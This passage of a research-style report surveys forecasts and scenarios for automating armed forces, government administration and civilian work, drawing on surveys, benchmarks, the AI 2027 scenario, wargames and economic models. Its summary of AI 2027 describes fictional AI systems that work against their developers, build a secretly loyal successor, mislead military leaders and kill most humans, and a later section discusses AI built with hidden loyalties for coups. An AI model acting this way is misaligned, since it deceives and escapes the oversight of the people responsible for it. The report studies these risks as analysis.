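| Ban on lethal autonomy without human authorization | 56% |
| Ban on AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

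These American preferences could affect the order in which the US military automates, but they would not bind Russia or China. More practitioners wanted to ban autonomous cyber operations than autonomous killing, although Scharre expects AI to spread fastest in cyber operations. Scharre considers a complete ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic because armies have too much to gain from them, and favors "circuit breakers" instead.

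Nuclear weapons are the most likely exception to rapid automation. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate one, but it left out a proposal to also bar AI from nuclear targeting. If the language becomes law, a person will have to make the launch decision however capable AI becomes.

AI can still do much of the work that leads up to that decision. Armed forces are already adding it to the systems that detect launches, warn of attacks and advise decision-makers. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning would have little choice but to trust those systems. Practitioners in the 2026 survey feared a nuclear accident more than any other outcome. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), which draws on forecasts made with Metaculus in 2022, covers the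 entry of machine learning into nuclear command, control and communications. It recommends that senior officials and AI safety researchers work together on measures to build trust between nuclear powers.

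## What experts forecast for government administration

Government administration is mostly desk work, so automating it wouldn't require the robots that an army would need to hold a town. But it includes four kinds of work that machines could take over at very different times, and a single claim for disability benefit can involve all four. Recording the claimant's name and bank details is a routine transaction. Assessing how far someone with a fluctuating illness can walk is casework with discretion, because the rules leave room for an official's judgment. Telling a minister how much a stricter rule would save is policy advice. Signing that rule into force, or ruling on the claimant's appeal, is a decision that the law reserves to a particular person.

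Very few forecasts give a date for automating government administration. Researchers have estimated how much government work could be automated, and governments and consultancies have published scenarios, but no expert survey appears to give a year for replacing caseworkers, policy advisers or whole offices.

### The search for a date

Delphi studies of AI, an obvious source of expert forecasts, have mostly been about fields such as healthcare and education. In a Delphi study, organizers question the same experts in repeated rounds so that they can reconsider their answers.

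Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run large forecasting surveys since the 1970s. *【アンケート】第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024) is the invitation to the twelfth, which covers about 836 topics in eight fields. NISTEP asked experts when they expected each topic to become reality, looking ahead to 2055, and asked the same people again a few weeks later. Some topics may be close to office work, but the survey is about science and technology, so its dates would probably show when a system will exist, not when an agency could do without its staff.

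Other expert studies address the question less directly. The Finnish study *Algorithmic management in the context of organizational leadership and expert work* used three Delphi rounds to look ahead to 2035, but it covered organizations of specialists, such as professional firms. *Artificial Intelligence Risks and Challenges in the Spanish Public Administration* (Sobrino-García, 2021) collected expert judgments about risks in government, but not about dates. Public forecasting platforms don't appear to have a question about when a country will run a tax or benefits office without officials.

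The consultancy Gartner expects that by 2029, 70% of government agencies will require explanations and human involvement for all automated decisions that affect services to citizens, according to IT-Online. People would keep authority over exceptions, appeals and high-risk cases. Agencies might meet such a requirement with far fewer officials than they have now, so the prediction doesn't rule out large job losses.

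For most administrative work, the nearest dates come from general surveys of AI progress.

| Kind of work | Nearest dated forecast | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Routine transactions | ESPAI: AI could run a telephone banking service within ten years of 2023 | Covers a bank's phone line, not a public office |
| Casework with discretion | LEAP: AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century | AI may fail at a tenth of the tasks |
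| Policy advice | LEAP: the same date | Doesn't show whether ministers would rely on it |
| Decisions reserved by law | Gartner: most agencies require human involvement by 2029 | Doesn't show when the requirement might end |

LEAP's forecast date for AGI applies to caseworkers and policy advisers as well as intelligence analysts, and machines could also do most casework well before 2050. But the tenth of tasks at which AI may fail could be the disputed cases, in which case a benefits office would still need people after AGI arrived.

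### Scenarios for 2030

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios that officials can use to test their plans. The office deliberately gave them no probabilities. It built them by combining different outcomes for six uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, how widely people use it and how many workers it displaces, and scored each from 1 to 5.

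Two of the scenarios, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", score 3 for capability. In both, AI can do most of what a remote worker does by 2030, and public services have been transformed. Displacement scores 2 in "Augmented Growth", where people stay involved in most tasks for social, legal and practical reasons, and 4 in "Transformation Economy", where people still approve high-level decisions but overrule the AI less and less. The office evidently thinks that equally capable AI could displace very different numbers of workers. In a third scenario, "Slow Burn", public opposition deters some organizations from using AI in healthcare, education and criminal justice, where the state does much of the work.

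These scenarios are poorly suited to predicting when government administration will be automated, because the Government Office for Science assumed that the UK government would not intervene with new policies. That assumption makes sense for testing policies, but it leaves out the choices of the ministers and senior officials who would decide whether to automate government offices.

Other foresight exercises also look ahead to 2030. *Exekutive KI 2030* (Opiela, Mohabbat Kar and colleagues, 2018) presents scenarios for AI in German public administration, including one titled "The fabulous world of AI". In one scenario from *4 AI futures for government*, by the consultancy EY, AI has become "the workhorse of public administration" by 2030, though EY calls its scenarios illustrative. The writers chose 2030 in advance, so their scenarios are not several independent forecasts for that year.

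### Counting routine transactions

The most detailed estimate for routine work comes from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024) examined 377 services that UK central government offers online. It estimates that these handle about 965 million transactions a year, including more than 600 million checks by people or computers on whether a vehicle is taxed. The study excluded services that only supply information, along with some that the researchers could not classify or access. The remaining 201 services require a decision and handle about 143 million of the transactions.

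For each of the 201, a researcher read the web page, followed the application process and inferred what officials would have to do. The researchers matched these steps to a standard list of 193 tasks, which they classed as routine (repetitive and based on rules) or non-routine. Each service then received a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of routine tasks}}{\text{number of all tasks}}$$

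Straub and colleagues call a service highly automatable if it scores at least 0.75, as a service with eight tasks would if six of them were routine. Of the 201 services, 149 reached that score, including all those of the two driving agencies. Those 149 services handle 84% of the transactions. National security vetting and appeals against visa decisions were among the lowest scorers.

The estimate is rough. No agency checked the lists of tasks, and many of the transaction counts date from 2017 or earlier. The researchers also counted only transactions that start a service. For example, they included about 444,000 new claims a year for a disability benefit, but not the work of managing nearly 1.4 million existing claims.

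The score may understate what newer AI can do, because it treats all non-routine work as hard to automate. The researchers took a second look at 20 services that scored below 0.75 and judged that generative AI, which can write text and answer questions, had medium potential to help with 14 of them and high potential to help with one.

### Why 84% is not a date

The 84% figure does not depend on the year. Straub and colleagues borrowed their method from economists who studied ordinary computers and called a task routine if a programmer could write down its rules. Conventional software could therefore have done many of these tasks years ago. The researchers had no measure of how many were already automated in 2024, so the 84% may include some that were.

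That figure also isn't a share of officials. Straub and colleagues calculate that saving one minute on each highly automatable transaction would free about 2 million working hours a year, or 1,200 years of full-time work. Central government employs around 500,000 civil servants, so this is about 0.25% of their time. Even saving ten minutes would free less than 3%. The researchers don't believe AI can directly replace the staff who deliver these services.

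Other research from the Turing Institute suggests similarly modest savings. Microsoft, which sells AI tools for office work, says the institute found that civil servants spend about 30 minutes a day on emails and that AI could cut this effort by over 70%. That would save roughly 21 minutes, or 5% of a working day.

A service can also depend on officials even when most of its tasks can be automated. A forecaster would need to know when machines will be able to do the remaining tasks and how fast agencies will adopt the software to turn the share of tasks that can be automated into a date for full automation. German tax offices have been slow to adopt it.

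### Government work in GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests more demanding work. It covers nine large sectors of the US economy, including government. In each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total pay among those in which at least 60% of the work is digital. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own jobs, and these tasks would take an expert seven hours on average. Other professionals then compared the AI's work with a human expert's without being told which was which.

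Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons across all sectors. Government was one of the sectors where the strongest models came close to parity with the experts. In updated results, the top model matched or beat the experts about 74% of the time across all sectors.

The government result covers only five occupations: compliance officers, administrative services managers, social workers, supervisors of police and detectives, and recreation workers. It does not cover tax inspectors, benefits officers or policy advisers. Patwardhan and colleagues used five tasks per occupation for the comparisons, so the government result is based on 25 tasks.

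GDPval also leaves out tasks that require personal data, an employer's own software or communication between people, and a social worker's job involves all three. GDPval can show that AI writes a good report when given the facts, but a caseworker first has to find out what happened, perhaps from a family that doesn't want to talk. In a separate test, the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, and GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Discretionary casework is therefore further from automation than near-parity suggests.

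### Text and rules

Government administration could be automated early because government offices mostly process text according to written rules, which suits language models. The Turing and GDPval results are evidence that this is feasible. Economists also consider clerical work highly exposed to AI. Staff shortages could speed up automation too, since an office that cannot fill its posts can automate without dismissing anyone.

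Written rules alone are not enough to automate government administration, since conventional software has not replaced the staff of tax offices. A government office that keeps too many clerks also has no rival to drive it out of business, whereas a company can lose its customers and an army can lose a war. Budget cuts and impatient voters do put some pressure on governments. The UK government hopes to save £45 billion by modernizing public services, but it could miss that target.

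Policy advice may change sooner than the difficulty of the work suggests, because the law usually reserves decisions to particular people but lets them take advice from anyone. A minister can consult an AI system without a new computer system or an act of parliament. Scenarios such as *AI 2027* include AI advisers to leaders, but there seems to be no expert forecast of when they will replace human advisers. In *How AI will reshape government analysis*, Ancell, writing as head of foresight at a Cabinet Office data center, leaves open whether future analysis will be "human-led, AI-assisted, or AI-driven".

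### Accountability, appeals and old systems

One argument that administration will be automated late is that the law restricts it. Since 2017, Germany's general law on administrative procedure has allowed a machine to issue a decision by itself only if another law permits it and the decision involves no discretion. Most casework doesn't meet these conditions, however good the machine is. The Government Office for Science notes evidence that AI tends to complement government officials more than it replaces them, because their work involves so much judgment.

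Requiring an official to check every decision limits the savings. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a task takes if a professional reviews the AI's attempt and redoes the work when it isn't good enough:

$$T = M + R + (1-w)H$$

Here *M* is the machine's working time, *R* is the review time, *w* is the chance that the attempt is good enough, and *H* is the time a person needs to do the task alone. People took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review one. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and succeeded 39% of the time, so the whole process is only 1.12 times as fast as a person working alone. Even if every attempt were good enough, the review time would limit the process to about 3.6 times a person's speed. Reviewers would probably get faster with practice, and short transactions need less checking than seven-hour tasks. Still, a strict rule of this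 kind could keep many officials in their jobs long after machines could do the work.

Governments can avoid this cost by checking only suspicious cases, as German tax offices do. Those offices still automate only a small share of returns, so the law is not the only obstacle.

Appeal rights protect fewer jobs than they seem to, because most people who renew a driving license, for example, never appeal. An agency could automate renewals and keep a small team for disputes. That team would need to grow if the machines made more mistakes than officials do. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the 120 million highly automatable transactions in the Turing estimate would produce 120,000 wrong decisions a year.

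Old computer systems are an obstacle to automation today, and Microsoft reports that they cost the UK government billions in lost productivity. But they may not delay automation for decades. Even in "Slow Burn", the Government Office for Science's most cautious scenario, AI writes nearly all code by 2030, which should make replacing old software much cheaper. Reorganizing government offices could take longer. ai@cam (2025), the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, argues that the public sector will need to work differently to benefit from AI.

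The legal obstacle is the hardest to put a date on, because governments can remove it themselves. A parliament that values appeals and personal responsibility could keep people in charge of decisions indefinitely, while a ruler who controlled parliament and wanted to get rid of obstructive officials could change the law in a few weeks.

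## Scenarios and exercises in which the military or government automates early

Scenario writers have to choose whether armies, government offices or civilian jobs are automated first, which survey questions about single milestones can't show. In the best-known recent scenario, AI advises the government's leaders and runs weapons before most people lose their jobs.

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research, and its AI then spreads through the government, the armed forces and the economy. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland leads the all-time rankings of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The story was their and their co-authors' best guess at how events might unfold. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

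### The story by date

OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research, because this helps it pull ahead of its rivals. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the effect with a multiplier, where 1.5 means that one week of work with AI improves the company's algorithms as much as a week and a half without it. The multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 4 in March 2027, when AI becomes a better programmer than any human, and to 10 in June. By then most of OpenBrain's human researchers can't contribute anything useful, though removing all of them would still halve the pace. By September the multiplier is about 50.

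In the scenario, the Department of Defense starts buying more from OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but its procurement rules slow the process. In February 2027 officials see Agent-2, a model that can run as thousands of copies to search enemy networks for weaknesses. China steals it the same month, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The cabinet considers nationalizing the company but decides to wait.

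In AI 2027, employers get their first really capable system, Agent-3-mini, in July 2027. It costs a tenth as much as OpenBrain's best model and still outperforms the typical OpenBrain employee. Companies almost stop hiring new programmers, and startups promise to disrupt nearly every white-collar profession. In October a newspaper reveals that OpenBrain's researchers suspect their newest model, Agent-4, of working against them. The government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company managers and officials, which votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one ending for each outcome of the vote.

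In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, and Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that is secretly loyal to Agent-4. By December 2027 cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult Agent-5 directly, and almost all do so for hours a day. In 2028 it convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AI makes the same claim about the United States in Beijing. The generals overcome their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. Both countries create special economic zones, where an AI plans production and the government waives most regulations, and by the end of the year factories there are making a million robots a month. In 2029 people realize they are obsolete, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly all of them.

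In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, and OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds models its researchers can monitor. In November 2027 the president forces five rival US companies to end their AGI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The special zones open in early 2028. By May robots match human dexterity in most kinds of movement, and the Pentagon gets them first. A treaty with China calms the arms race over the summer, and by October AI "bureaucrats" are helping the US drug regulator approve new medicines.

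### When each domain stops needing people

*AI 2027* has no list of dates on which people become dispensable, so the table infers them from events in the two endings.

| Kind of work | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Second half of 2027 | Around April 2028 |
| Government | During 2028, when leaders almost always accept the AI's recommendations | AI officials at work by October 2028, but a human committee keeps control |
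| Armed forces | 2028 to 2029 | Robot army from May 2028, much smaller than human armies; no date for replacing soldiers |
| Most civilian jobs | 2029 | Early 2030s |

In the race ending, the government stops needing human judgment first, then the army stops needing soldiers, and then the economy stops needing most workers. But all three changes happen within about two years, and the uncertainty in each date is much larger than that.

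The order also depends on which event one looks at. In the scenario, the Pentagon expands its AI contracts in the same months of 2026 in which junior programmers start struggling to find work, so neither domain is clearly first to use AI. Feasibility doesn't separate the domains much, because by December 2027 AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task, including the desk work of generals, tax inspectors and accountants. The differences come almost entirely from how quickly each domain adopts AI, which the ESPAI respondents were told to ignore.

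In the race ending, hardly any officials are dismissed before they become unnecessary. By 2029 leaders and managers still hold their positions but are only acting out their jobs, so a count of government employees would not show the change.

The slowdown ending delays AI research by some months but not robot production. Its factories are on course to make a million robots a month by mid-2028, about half a year earlier than in the race ending. The committee's caution applies to software, and the arms race with China continues until the treaty. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the race ending (the middle column of the table) the only realistic path and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending.

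### Why the state comes before most workers

The government gets a head start in the scenario because OpenBrain keeps its models secret. OpenBrain decides in January 2027 not to release Agent-2, and outside the company only a few dozen US officials, along with Chinese spies, know what it can do. Agent-5 reaches the cabinet in December 2027 but the public only in 2028. A real company might release its best model, because withholding it would lose revenue and a competitor could sell something similar. Employers would then have access as early as the Pentagon, and they can usually buy technology faster.

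Kokotajlo and colleagues answer that the public is already months behind what AI companies have internally, and that a few months will matter far more once AI does the research. If AI makes algorithms improve 50 times faster, a three-month delay equals more than twelve years of progress at the ordinary rate. If it only doubles the pace, the same delay equals six months. Secrecy would therefore give the state a large head start over employers only if research sped up enormously.

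Because of rivalry with China, American leaders in these scenarios hand over decisions they would otherwise keep. A reader commenting on *AI 2040*, a newer scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, objects that most politicians see AI and China as separate issues, and would have to believe in superintelligence before they saw a race to build it. In *AI 2027*, China begins merging its AI companies into a single national effort in mid-2026. By that summer this did not seem to have happened, as Kokotajlo's team acknowledged.

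The team replies that leaders will be forced to care. *AI 2027* treats a lead in superintelligence as a decisive military advantage, so the country behind must fight, make a deal or in effect surrender. This is a good reason to expect a race eventually, but it doesn't show when the race would start. If governments began to take the threat seriously three years after AI could do most office work, employers would have had three years to replace people before the military felt any urgency.

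The third assumption is that software improves much faster than factories can expand, which makes robots scarce at first. In the scenario, OpenBrain starts buying a tenth of America's car factories in February 2028, enough to make about 100,000 robots a month. The Pentagon gets the first robots, so it can automate before other buyers.

An army is also small compared with a workforce. The United States has roughly 1.3 million people on active military duty and 160 million people in work. At a million robots a month, factories could build one for every person on active duty in about six weeks. Building one for every worker would take more than thirteen years, or nearly four if output doubled every year. This is only a rough guide, because many jobs need no robot and one robot may do the work of several people or of none. But it shows why manual workers could keep their jobs longer than soldiers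 even if their work is no harder to automate.

Both halves of this assumption may be wrong. A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow software progress, however many AI researchers a company runs. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly account for this, since 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer only quadruple OpenBrain's pace of research. In their story, AI takes one year to go from research engineer to surpassing people at everything, but they think this step could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. Five years would give employers and factories time to adapt, and the state's lead could disappear.

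The factories could also be slower than the story assumes. The story cites the conversion of car plants to make aircraft and tanks in the Second World War, and notes that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. These comparisons make fast production believable once a design works, but engineers have refined cars for a century, and an infantry robot would be new. If robots took ten years longer than software, government offices could be almost empty while armies still needed soldiers to hold ground.

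Finally, governments have to permit the special zones, even though the public in the story dislikes AI so much that it might be expected to block robot factories. OpenBrain's net approval rating is −35% in July 2027, and by October 20% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem. In *AI 2027* the government placates the public with training programs and unemployment insurance, investors put trillions of dollars into the zones, and displaced workers move there for very high salaries. The AI also lobbies for all this, but Kokotajlo and colleagues maintain that the plot would work even if the AI were no more persuasive than an ordinary corporate lobbyist.

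That is plausible for a few zones during an arms race, but much less plausible without one. The secrecy and the Pentagon's priority for robots are also much less plausible without an arms race. Most of the order therefore depends on rivalry with China, and the other assumptions are not independent reasons to expect the army to automate before the workforce.

### A government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, described a similar path in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays published ten months before *AI 2027*. He thought it strikingly plausible that AGI would arrive by 2027 and that automated AI research would then quickly produce superintelligence, giving whoever had it an overwhelming military advantage. The two works differ mainly on who would be in charge. Aschenbrenner argued that no startup could handle superintelligence and expected the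 US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

In *AI 2027* the state never goes that far. It shares a committee with OpenBrain in both endings, and company heads keep their seats even in the slowdown ending, where the president shuts down the rival projects. A government project would probably strengthen the military's claim to the first systems, since defense would be the reason for the project. It might do little for tax or benefits offices, which could have to wait for a civilian version. "The state" can therefore automate early in one of these scenarios while most of its employees' work stays the same.

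### Robot soldiers before mass unemployment

Automated forces could change who holds power long before they replace a whole army. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains that if AI could do the work of soldiers and civil servants, a leader could replace them with systems loyal only to that leader and would no longer need to win anyone over.

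Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. A head of state or a general might openly have machines built to obey one person. The head of an AI company might build hidden loyalties into its systems, so that military robots appear to serve the government until the coup. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan against opponents who have nothing comparable. Forethought considers all of this possible even in established democracies.

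In *AI 2027*, once a country's AI-controlled army is stronger than its human army, power depends on who controls the machines and no longer on what human soldiers are willing to fight for. A country could cross this threshold while most of its soldiers are still in uniform and nearly all its civilians are still at work.

A coup may not require that much. Plotters have often succeeded with a few loyal units in the capital while the rest of the army stayed in barracks, and a few thousand robots might do the same job. They would need to guard a parliament and a television station, but not to repair engines, feed an army or occupy a foreign city, which are among the hardest military jobs to automate.

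Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest training military AI to obey the law, testing it aggressively for willingness to help with a coup, and having it stay out of any real constitutional crisis so that human soldiers can settle it. The last safeguard works only while there is a human army strong enough to do that, so it would be most useful early in military automation and useless by the end.

### How the dates have moved

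The team has changed its dates several times since April 2025. At publication, Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer was already 2030, three years later than in the story. In July 2025 the team revised its model, which moved the model's median another year and a half later. The team now forecasts a slightly easier milestone, the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

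The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that, over the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main evidence for the change was METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of how quickly this length doubles from every five and a half months to every four.

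Kokotajlo also relaxed the requirement for the Automated Coder, which had been 80% success on tasks that take a person three years. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo reduced the task length to one year. This removes about 1.6 doublings (3 ≈ 2<sup>1.6</sup>), or a little over six months at the new rate. A substantial part of the shift thus came from a changed opinion about what performance is sufficient, which benchmarks can't settle.

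By the summer of 2026 the team had found another way to estimate the date, and the forecasts became only slightly earlier. It uses the speedup that AI gives to programmers. Kokotajlo put the current speedup at 2 and the speedup at the Automated Coder at 20, and assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months. The waiting time is then

$$5 \times \log_2\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

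which leads to the spring of 2028. The team also judged that events since April 2025 had moved at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. Brendan Halstead, who had joined the forecasts, was more cautious and gave a 60% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

None of these revisions is direct evidence about the order in which the three domains will be automated, because the milestone concerns programmers at one kind of company. The team has also clarified that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so bringing the dates forward by eighteen months doesn't mean that an army or a ministry will act eighteen months sooner.

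### A plan in which jobs go first

*AI 2040*, from July 2026, reverses part of the order. It describes "Plan A", a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to ban runaway improvement in AI and verify that both comply, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They also limit robot production.

Civilian work still disappears quickly. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), an introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. Superintelligence arrives at least several years later, whereas in *AI 2027* it arrives before most people lose their jobs. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected employment to stay far higher, even with rapid progress in AI.

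World output grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, according to a scenario footnote that the critical reader quotes. At that rate, output doubles about every sixteen months. A payment called the Citizen's Dividend distributes the gains, so the average person becomes about 200 times richer.

The two scenarios come from the same team and reflect similar views about what AI can do, but they assume different politics. Mass unemployment comes after superintelligence in *AI 2027* and before it in the plan. The plan's deal removes most of the reason for secrecy and for giving the Pentagon the first robots, while employers can keep using the AI that the deal allows. The comparison isn't clean, because the plan also slows AI down by ten years and the team chose events it would like to see. But it suggests that the early military automation in *AI 2027* comes from the arms race more than from the technology.

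The reader who objected to the team's view of politicians also noticed that *AI 2040* leaves AI companies in private hands. If voters are frightened and dislike the companies, a candidate could promise a government takeover, and US law already provides ways to carry one out. A takeover might move the order of automation back towards Aschenbrenner's, with officials deciding who uses the best AI.

### What happened in the exercises

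*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It doesn't list the exercises' players, rules or results, so readers can't tell how often the Pentagon was the first to get robots. The exercises may have made the scenario more coherent, but they are not independent evidence for it.

*Intelligence Rising*, a game about a race to build advanced AI, is much better documented. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. Players divide into four teams, usually the US and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country. Each turn represents two years, during which each team chooses two policy actions and decides what AI research to pursue, openly or in secret. A facilitator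 then decides the outcome, often by rolling dice. The game ends around the time somebody builds "radically transformative AI", which could change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

Most games had 8 to 12 players. The groups included university courses, think tanks, student societies, four AI companies and two insurers. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. In at least ten games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance. No game is listed as played by a ministry or an armed force, although three are listed only as "other". The players knew a lot about AI, but probably much less about how generals or top civil servants make decisions.

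Autonomous weapons came up repeatedly in the games. The US government would ask a technology company to develop them, the company's players would argue among themselves, and in quite a few games they agreed in return for resources or favorable policy. Some did the work in secret. Governments were otherwise slow. Some government players were still occupied with misinformation, data rules and autonomous weapons even when companies were pursuing large-scale automation of jobs. This is consistent with states buying military AI early but responding late to job losses.

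Full government control usually came late or not at all. China's government and its company acted almost as one team from the beginning. In the United States, the government and the company tended to form a partnership near the end, and the company still decided whether to deploy the final system. US players very rarely used the Defense Production Act, which the president uses in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* to take computing power from OpenBrain's rivals.

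Facilitators almost always asked the team with transformative AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever did, which also favors the race ending. In quite a few games, however, the losing side attacked to stop the other from deploying its system, which neither country does in *AI 2027*.

The game's design influenced some of these results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed it so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, so slow governments are partly a product of the rules. Autonomous weapons are one of the technologies on a chart that players work through, which makes a deal over them likely. When a US team tries to nationalize a company, it has to pass extra checks that represent opposition in Congress or in court. In games with a treaty, the facilitator may ask each team privately whether it wants to comply or defect, which could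 give players the idea of defecting.

Other results are harder to attribute to the rules. Nothing forced US companies to accept weapons contracts, and the teams that refused to wait were explicitly given the choice, though building transformative AI was also how they could win. The evidence is still weak because the three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and then interpreted it from memory, with written reports for only 17 of the 43 games.

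The game can't test whether workers would lose their leverage before or after soldiers and officials, because no team represents any of these groups. The designers tried adding other teams early on and found that players with neither advanced AI nor power over those who had it could do very little. Unemployment can cause unrest, which the facilitator considers before rolling dice to decide the next US election.

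## Scenarios in which the economy automates first and the state follows

Private employers pay for far more work than armies and government offices do, so an AI company that wants revenue has good reason to sell to them first. Several writers therefore expect AI to spread through civilian jobs before it changes the state. The order is mostly reversed in *AI 2027*, where the government gets the best systems before most employers do because of secrecy and rivalry with China.

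The state can follow the economy in two ways. Government offices and armies can adopt AI after companies do. Or the state can keep its human staff but treat citizens differently, because it no longer depends on their work.

### Ordinary work before research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make the economic case in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI now lists both as former employees. They disagree with the heads of several AI companies, who expect AI to benefit the world mainly by speeding up research and development (R&D).

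Erdil and Barnett think people overrate how much R&D adds to growth. US labor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and they attribute only about 0.4 percentage points of that to public and private R&D together. About half of the growth came from giving workers more machinery, buildings and other capital. The United States spends about 20 times as much on all labor as on labor for R&D. By their estimate, 1% more labor raises output by about 0.6%, probably five times the effect of 1% more R&D. They therefore expect AI to create most of its value in ordinary jobs.

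Erdil and Barnett also make an argument about timing, since the most valuable use of AI need not come first. The US government's occupational database lists 14 tasks for medical scientists. Erdil and Barnett judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of them, including only one of the five most important. The other tasks include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They argue that AI that could do all of these tasks could already do most routine jobs.

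Medical science is a convenient example for them because much of it is done in a laboratory. AI research, by contrast, is done almost entirely on computers, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for 2026 suggest that parts of it are among the first work to be automated. Their argument holds up better for AI research as a whole occupation, since people at these companies still choose most of the research questions.

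Erdil and Barnett also doubt that automated AI research would lead quickly to superintelligence. In a "software-only singularity", AI researchers improve their own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, which lets more of them run and make further improvements. But they also need chips for experiments. A standard formula for combining two inputs shows how a shortage of one can limit the pace of research:

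$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

Here *C* is computing power for experiments, *L* is research effort, and σ measures how easily one can replace the other. Both inputs start at 1, and the equal weights are only an illustration. Economists have estimated σ at 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing. With that value, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could speed up research only about fivefold without more chips. If σ were 1 or higher, there would be no ceiling. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, so the comparison with manufacturing is weak evidence.

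If Erdil and Barnett are right, people will live through several waves of job losses before AI transforms science or the economy. Voters would have time to react, probably while soldiers and officials were still human. But Erdil and Barnett do not discuss armies or government offices, and they give no years.

### From computing power to automated tasks

Epoch's GATE model is a mathematical version of a similar view. Erdil discussed it on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, along with the case for broad automation. In the model, AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks as effective compute grows. Effective compute is the amount of computing used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Running the AI also takes chips, so the supply of chips limits how much of this work it actually does.

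Automation raises output, and the model divides the extra output between consumption and investment. Investment can go into ordinary capital, chips, or research on better chips and algorithms. More chips and better algorithms increase effective compute, and the cycle repeats. Tasks that AI cannot yet do slow the cycle, because the economy needs them alongside the automated ones.

The central step can be written in simplified form as

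$$f = \frac{\log E - \log E_0}{\log E_1 - \log E_0}$$

where *f* is the share of tasks AI can do, *E* is effective compute, and *E*₀ and *E*₁ are the amounts needed for the first and last tasks. Suppose the last task needs a million times as much as the first. Each tenfold increase in effective compute then automates another sixth of all tasks. Erdil and Barnett put recent growth in both experimental computing and software efficiency at three to four times a year. If effective compute for training grew at the combined rate, it would increase about tenfold a year, and AI would go from the first task to the last in about six years. If the last task needed a trillion times as much, it would take about twelve.

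GATE assumes that tasks become automatable in order of the computing power they require. It doesn't specify individual tasks, so it can't show whether checking tax returns comes before driving trucks. It also doesn't model the army or civil service separately. Automation would depart from the model's order if an army rushed to automate during a war or a parliament reserved some decisions for people.

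### Erdil's date

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has since given 2040 as his median date for full automation, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Patel's summary doesn't define full automation or give separate dates for the military and the government.

In the same conversation, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20%. They disagree mainly about the software-only singularity.

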